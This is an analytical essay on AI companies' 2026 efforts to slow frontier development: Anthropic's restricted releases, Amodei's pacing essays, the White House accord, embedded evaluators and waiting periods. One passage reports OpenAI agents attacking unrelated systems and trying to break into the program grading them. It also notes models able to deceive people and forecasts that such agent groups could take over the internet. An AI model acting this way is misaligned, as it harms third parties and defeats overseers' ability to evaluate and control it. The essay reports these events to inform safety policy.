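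Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the organisers made the February change one of their main charges. They are right that Anthropic weakened its pledge, but their statement's claim that it did so "quietly" is unfair, since Anthropic published the new text with a long explanation. The organisers also accept that Anthropic's rivals are racing to build the same technology. They single out Anthropic because of the gap between the company's image and its conduct, so their statement is not evidence that Anthropic is more dangerous than OpenAI or Google.

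Some critics had made that stronger claim or come close to it. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In his view, both companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). His criticism was about their general priorities, not a specific precaution that either had skipped.

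When Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary to have confidence" that the company's AI systems are safe and will stay under human control, whatever the business or political pressure (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). A spokesperson later told Nolan that Anthropic was trying to create a "race to the top on safety". Neither Amodei nor the spokesperson was replying directly to the statement.

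Amodei's promise had no exception for what rivals might do, so it sounded stricter than the February policy. But he gave no threshold or test, and Anthropic will decide when it is confident enough. Investors may also make waiting harder. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the seven directors, but the seven founders can dissolve the trust if a majority of voting shareholders agree. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that founders and employees could use this power to override the trust in a dispute over whether to delay a model.

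Nate Soares, who signed the statement, challenged the idea that racing more safely than others is enough. Writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he argued that a company that chooses to build such a dangerous technology has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that force it to race. By that standard, Anthropic should be judged mainly on how hard it works for a common rule. Anthropic lists policy advocacy among the ways it promotes its recommendations, but the statement's organisers accuse it of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

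### Restricted releases

Anthropic has held back in practice as well as in its written commitments. It kept its first Claude model private in 2022, until ChatGPT had changed the market. In April 2026 it revealed Claude Mythos Preview but restricted access. *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason* (Vermes, 2026) quotes the company as saying that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. A restricted release gives defenders time to fix flaws before criminals have a tool as good at finding them.

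Anthropic later found a way to sell such a model more widely. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

This split is far cheaper than withholding a model from everyone. Suppose a model would earn $1 billion a month, and safeguards would drive away customers who account for 3% of that. Keeping the model private for three months would cost $3 billion in sales, while releasing it with the safeguards would cost $90 million over the same period. A company can afford the safeguards even when it has close rivals.

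OpenAI also limited access to GPT-6 Astra at first, but only for days, which left much less time to fix software flaws than a restriction lasting months would have. Companies that publish their models' weights, as DeepSeek did with R1, cannot restrict access afterwards.

The French company Mistral, which publishes its models' weights and came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, does not see restricted access as the safer choice. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), it argued that customers can add the safety controls they need, and that it is also risky for a few companies to decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else. But these controls do little to stop a criminal, who can remove them after downloading the weights.

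Vermes raises a different doubt, that AI companies turn alarming stories about their models into publicity. If a restricted release makes a model seem more impressive, a company may gain from its caution, and the release is weaker evidence of what it would give up for safety. Restrictions can also fail. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it might misjudge which abilities to restrict, and that people might get around its limits.

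### Whether restraint cost Anthropic its lead

There is no sign that Anthropic lost its lead by restricting Mythos Preview. Its Fable models still topped independent rankings in September and November 2026, and its stock market listing raised a record sum. It might have earned more or moved further ahead had it released the model to everyone.

The main reason is probably that a restricted release limits sales but not research. Anthropic could keep using the model itself and learning from the organisations that had access. Its restraint in 2022 put it at a greater disadvantage, because OpenAI won a huge number of users with ChatGPT in the meantime. Anthropic still caught up later, as firms can in a continuing race.

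A lead may also have made it easier for Anthropic to restrict access. If no rival sells a model as good at finding software flaws, customers who cannot get Mythos have no better model to switch to. Once a rival sells one, Anthropic loses customers each month it keeps access restricted. Anthropic's move from a restricted preview in April to the widely available Fable by September fits this explanation. It also fits a simpler one, that Anthropic needed those months to build safeguards good enough for a general release.

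Anthropic's policy is to delay a highly capable model when the company is clearly ahead, but the commitment ends if it loses its lead. This supports the view that restraint depends on having a lead. Delaying training would test that restraint much more severely than restricting a release, because Anthropic would give up progress as well as sales while its rivals caught up.

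## The 2026 proposals to slow AI development together

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk backed the letter. Dawn (2026) noted that such appeals had little success.

The proposals of 2026 came from AI companies. In June, Anthropic supported a pause, provided that several leading laboratories in more than one country stopped on the same terms, according to Fortune (2026). In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a milder measure he called pacing, which meant deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping development. By early December Anthropic had postponed some of its own work, but there was little sign that any rival had slowed in response.

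### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for wanting to slow AI development. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation. He feared that this recursive self-improvement could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

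His other reason was an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program grading them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei thought that a more capable group that behaved as badly could be catastrophic, and that within six to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. This forecast comes from the head of a rival company, though he added that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

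Amodei's plan had three steps:

- Every company that builds frontier models, the most capable in existence at the time, would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

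Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have learned much from the models of the time. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. By 2026 researchers had models that could deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, and he thought that an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the danger. His argument is good for research but weaker for government, because officials could have used a pause in 2023 to work out how to inspect laboratories. Three years later they still had no settled way to do it.

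### Agreement within hours, and a report of a new model

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all backed the essay within hours, according to Parekh. Their endorsements are weak evidence that anyone would slow down, because a company gives up nothing by agreeing in public. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed with the essay. He had a commercial reason to do so, since companies that train fewer models may buy fewer chips.

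Six days after the essay, Wang, Hu and Vinn (2026), in *Exclusive-Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, reported for Reuters that Anthropic was considering launching a new model. Three sources told them the aim was to counter the momentum OpenAI had gained from GPT-6 Astra. A launch would not have contradicted the essay, in which Anthropic's chief executive asked companies to take enough time over safety, not to stop releasing models. But if the sources were right, a rival's success was affecting Anthropic's plans within a week of the call to slow down.

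Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. That fits the report, although the sources may have meant a different model.

### The White House accord

On 14 September, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax, according to the Associated Press. On 29 September he hosted technology leaders at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on what Trump calls "super intelligence". The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists these as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

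Several layers are useful because one may catch what another misses. If each of the four missed one serious problem in five, and their mistakes were unrelated, all four would miss only about one in 600. But their mistakes are probably related, because auditors and directors both depend heavily on what a company's staff tell them. A problem that the staff overlook or hide can therefore get past every layer.

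*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also sets no limit on the speed of development, so Gan expects that it will not slow the race. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

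The accord is still closer to a common rule than anything the American companies had agreed to before 2026, because rivals accepted the same kinds of checks at the same time. It refers only vaguely to possible future laws.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models, access similar to its employees' (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. In mid-November, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026).

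The model for this is banking, where government supervisors work alongside a bank's own staff. The comparison is only partly accurate, because a bank cannot send its supervisors away, whereas METR is inside Anthropic and OpenAI at their invitation.

In November, METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A rival or a regulator would have struggled to measure that from outside. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms find it easier to hold back when each learns quickly that the other has sped up. METR now works inside two of the leading rivals, so it could help each learn when the other speeds up, if both let it publish enough.

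Evaluators do not slow AI development themselves. A company could give them full access, let them report that its research was accelerating, and continue without slowing down.

### A 14-day wait, a proposed law and a delayed model

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law for frontier companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and announced what Anthropic would do without one. Under the law, companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally. They would also have to allow embedded evaluators and testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Once a company's models reached certain levels of capability, it could not develop more capable ones without matching improvements in safety. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas.

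The law would also limit recursive self-improvement by requiring a company that trains a significantly more capable frontier model to wait before using it to improve future models. Amodei suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen.

As an experiment, Anthropic itself adopted a wait of only 14 days, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security research.

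The third period, which is unrelated to either wait, is a delay of at least six weeks at Anthropic. The company put off pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to better align the model with people's intentions.

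A waiting period delays progress by less than its length, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose a new model would make research 20% faster. In a 14-day wait, the company does 14 days' worth of work instead of 16.8. It can make up the difference in 2.3 days with the new model, so progress is delayed by only that long. If the new model would double the speed of research, the same wait causes a seven-day delay. A 90-day wait would cause a delay of 15 days in the first case and 45 in the second. The rule therefore delays progress most when self-improvement is fastest, which is when Amodei thinks it is most dangerous.

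Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, has estimated how much delay each measure would cause. The table gives the median estimates from *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026).

| Measure | Who would have to follow it | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| **14-day wait, kept up throughout AI's takeoff** | Anthropic | AI fully automates AI research 2 weeks later, and nearly all office work 4 weeks later |
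| **60- to 90-day wait from January 2027** | All frontier companies, if it became law | About 2 months later, and 3.5 to 5 months later |
| **Six-week delay in pretraining** | Anthropic, once | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |

These estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the last one is slightly too low. It is so small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since a six-week delay may be enough for a company to lose its lead while making almost no difference to when dangerous AI arrives.

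### How safety could spread through recruits and customers

Anthropic justifies taking part in the race partly by claiming to start a race to the top. Amodei writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media.

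A rival might copy Anthropic to keep its researchers, as an invented example shows. Suppose embedded evaluators would cost the rival $20 million a year in staff time and inconvenience, but without them it loses five researchers a year to Anthropic, each worth $10 million to it. Adopting evaluators would then save it $30 million a year. Afterwards neither company would have an advantage in recruiting, but neither could drop the evaluators without losing researchers to the other.

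In the same example, if postponing a model for two months costs $6 billion in revenue, the delay would pay for itself only if it kept 600 such researchers from leaving. Recruiting pressure can therefore get companies to adopt cheap precautions much more easily than it can get them to slow down. Customers could have more influence, but only if enough of them were willing to leave a faster company for a safer one.

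Amodei's account is the main evidence that the recruits have any effect, and he is not a neutral witness. The evidence would be stronger if records showed what recruits told other companies and when, and those companies then changed only the practices the recruits had mentioned, with no other reason to do so. OpenAI brought in embedded evaluators two months after Anthropic promised to, which is consistent with Anthropic having influenced it. But by then OpenAI had had a serious incident and had signed an accord that called for independent audits, so it might have brought them in without Anthropic's example.

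The 14-day wait will be a clearer test of Anthropic's influence on its rivals, because neither the accord nor any law requires one. If OpenAI or Google adopts a similar wait before Congress acts, that decision will be much harder to explain without Anthropic's influence.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) sees a flaw in the recruiting mechanism. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic may praise its safety practices to show that they would fit in, which could give their other potential employers a false impression of how much such practices matter to recruits. He usually likes the results anyway. His larger objection is that Anthropic's "top" is still far too low, so pulling others towards it does not justify speeding up the race to superintelligence.

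Amodei acknowledges that leading gives a company more influence on its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. He adds that a company can still have some influence when it is behind, which weakens the case for trying to stay in front. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls the strategy "deeply flawed" but accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

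### How anyone could check

When Anthropic floated a coordinated slowdown in June, it acknowledged that laboratories would need a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American. The same problem applies to Anthropic's own measures. In a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader asked whether the pause was real, suggesting that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause.

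The public can see when a company releases a model but not when it starts training one. Even a drop in electricity use at a data centre would be weak evidence that the company had slowed its training, because it might have moved the work elsewhere.

The 14-day wait is even harder to check. Anthropic decides whether a model "advances the frontier" and so whether the wait applies. It must also separate safety research, which can use the new model immediately, from research that makes later models more capable. A method for catching errors in a model's reasoning could count as either. Evaluators with access to internal records could judge such cases, but they would need time and a clear definition.

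### Competition law

AI companies that agreed to slow down together could break US antitrust law, which has no general exception for safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court replied that making exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the law.

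Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Companies face less legal risk if they agree on how to test for dangerous capabilities than if they agree on how fast to develop their models. Anthropic can also slow down alone without breaking competition law, because that involves no agreement with a rival.

AI companies could use an exemption to get the benefits of a cartel under the pretext of safety. Managers who are allowed to discuss training schedules could easily go on to discuss prices or divide up customers. Even if they did not, slower progress would give companies less reason to cut prices. OpenAI cut the price of its best model by 20% in November, apparently to match Anthropic, and customers would pay more if such cuts became rarer.

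This is a good argument against a broad exemption but a much weaker one against a law that sets the limit itself, as Amodei proposed in November, because the companies would then not need an agreement. They could still lobby over the details. An exemption could also cover only specific limits on training, with officials at every meeting and the agreement made public.

### Whether the leaders want to freeze their lead

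A firm that is ahead has a selfish reason to favor a rule that stops others from overtaking it. Anthropic ranked first on a leading index of AI models when Amodei published each essay. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

Anthropic's earlier proposal met similar suspicion in June. Sacks accused the company of racing ahead while warning of disaster, and wrote that "you want the government to save us from... you". The AI researcher Gary Marcus thought that Anthropic wanted people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take" before its stock market listing. Outlook Business reported both remarks. Anthropic's decision to postpone its next model is some evidence against Marcus's view, because the company made it after the listing and without any promise from rivals.

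Whether a rule preserves the companies' current ranking depends on its design. A limit on capabilities could keep every other company just below the leader, which would keep its customers. A waiting period would probably do the opposite, because it would stop the leader from using its best model for research, while a company with a less capable model might not have to wait at all. Parekh notes that the proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would not burden small newcomers either.

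The support from Altman and Musk is also some evidence against the charge, because their companies were behind Anthropic on that index and had little to gain from staying behind. However, they had promised nothing specific.

### Investors

Anthropic's own wait is much shorter than the one it recommends for everyone, which The Straits Times saw as a sign of pressure to satisfy investors and keep pace with rivals. A more charitable explanation is that a company falls behind when it waits alone, but can accept a longer delay without losing more ground if all its rivals must wait too.

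Investors did not seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% at $98.85 early on 30 November, after falling below their initial price of $83 the week before. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also reported the jump. Shareholders may have thought the delay made an expensive accident less likely, or that six weeks was too short to matter. One morning's trading does not show how they would react to a six-month delay.

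Altman seems to expect shareholders to make caution harder. He said in September that OpenAI would put off its own stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI still had investors to satisfy, though, as it was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion privately at the time.

### China

The most common objection to an American slowdown is that China would keep going. Amodei considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He estimates that American companies' models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

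In September he hoped pacing would give safety research an extra year or two, which is longer than the lead. If China did not slow down, even the 60- to 90-day wait could use up a significant part of that lead. The 3.5 to 5 months that Lifland estimates for the later milestone would use up about 30% to 80% of it, and Anthropic's 14-day wait would use up far less.

Amodei proposes to slow China by other means, mainly tighter export controls on advanced chips. A longer lead would give American companies more time to be careful. But the controls could make China less willing to cooperate, and Amodei wants its cooperation too. He welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would help in an emergency but would not slow AI development in either country.

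Two arguments from other researchers weaken the objection. Arbel and Tokson think American advances soon help Chinese companies, so an American slowdown might also slow China somewhat. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. If they are wrong, a long slowdown by the United States alone would only put China in the lead.

Lifland draws a different conclusion from the same short lead. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, and that the United States cannot slow down for that long alone, so it will probably need a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and to show China that the offer is serious. If negotiations failed and China was set on racing, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing. Lifland takes the danger more seriously than Amodei,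 but his plan depends on China responding to a pause before the lead runs out.

### Critics who want the companies to stop

The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI companies to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. In September he thought that Amodei was proposing to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to about 50, and that the only safe choice was to stop. After the second essay, he raised the lower speed to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of full self-improvement from extremely capable AI. Six waits of 14 days would total only 12 weeks, and the delay would be shorter in practice if research continued with older models.

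Häggström's criticism is fair if the danger is as great as he believes, and Amodei himself called the 14 days a "first small step". They disagree mainly about whether companies can learn to build such AI safely while building it. Amodei thinks good choices can make the risks "very small", while Häggström thinks nobody knows at what point development becomes too dangerous.

Another LessWrong reader, RogerDearnaley, defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only 60% if another company does. If somebody will build it anyway, Anthropic doubles the chance of a bad outcome, from 20% to 40%, by dropping out. The reasoning is sound, but every company can use it. If OpenAI's managers believe the same about their own company, neither company will stop, and at least one must be wrong about being the safer builder.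 The example is a stronger argument for a common rule than for trusting any particular company to race.

Lifland also doubts that companies or officials can judge whether safety has kept up with capability, because the science of assessing these risks is immature. He would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Such a limit would require fewer disputed judgements about each model, but inspectors would still have to tell research apart from serving customers, since both use the same chips.

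### What had slowed down by early December

Besides the two delays, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It was also moving over 100 staff to safety work, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Parekh adds that dozens of technical staff had already moved and that the next group includes several of Anthropic's most senior capability researchers.

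| Step at Anthropic | Position in early December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **General release of new frontier models** | Paused until its filters against misuse improve | Outsiders would notice a release |
| **Pretraining of the next model** | Put off from November to January or later | Company statement |
| **Full internal use of a frontier model** | Put off | Company statement |
| **14-day wait** | Promised for each new model that advances the frontier | Company statement |
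| **Transfer of staff to safety and security** | Dozens moved, over 100 more moving | Company statement |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Six METR staff with access since October | METR has published findings |

The pause in releases had done Anthropic little harm by then, because it had launched Fable 5.2 only three weeks before the announcement. Anthropic had taken about 70 days to replace Fable 5.1, so at the same pace customers would not have expected another model until about 18 January. The transfers may slow its research more than the 14-day wait does, because experienced people stop doing capability work for as long as they are assigned to safety. Anthropic also said the delay had helped it find and fix over 18,000 security problems in its own systems, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the problems were.

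Anthropic's rivals appeared to have done less to slow down. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and Google launched new Gemini models the same month, although Altman and Hassabis had both backed pacing in September. RogerDearnaley wrote that safety problems had slowed OpenAI about as much as Anthropic that autumn, but gave no source. Even if that is true, OpenAI was responding to those problems rather than to an agreement between the companies.

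Amodei has said that Anthropic will postpone pretraining again if its safety and security are not good enough in January. METR's staff could confirm when training starts, if Anthropic lets them publish the date.
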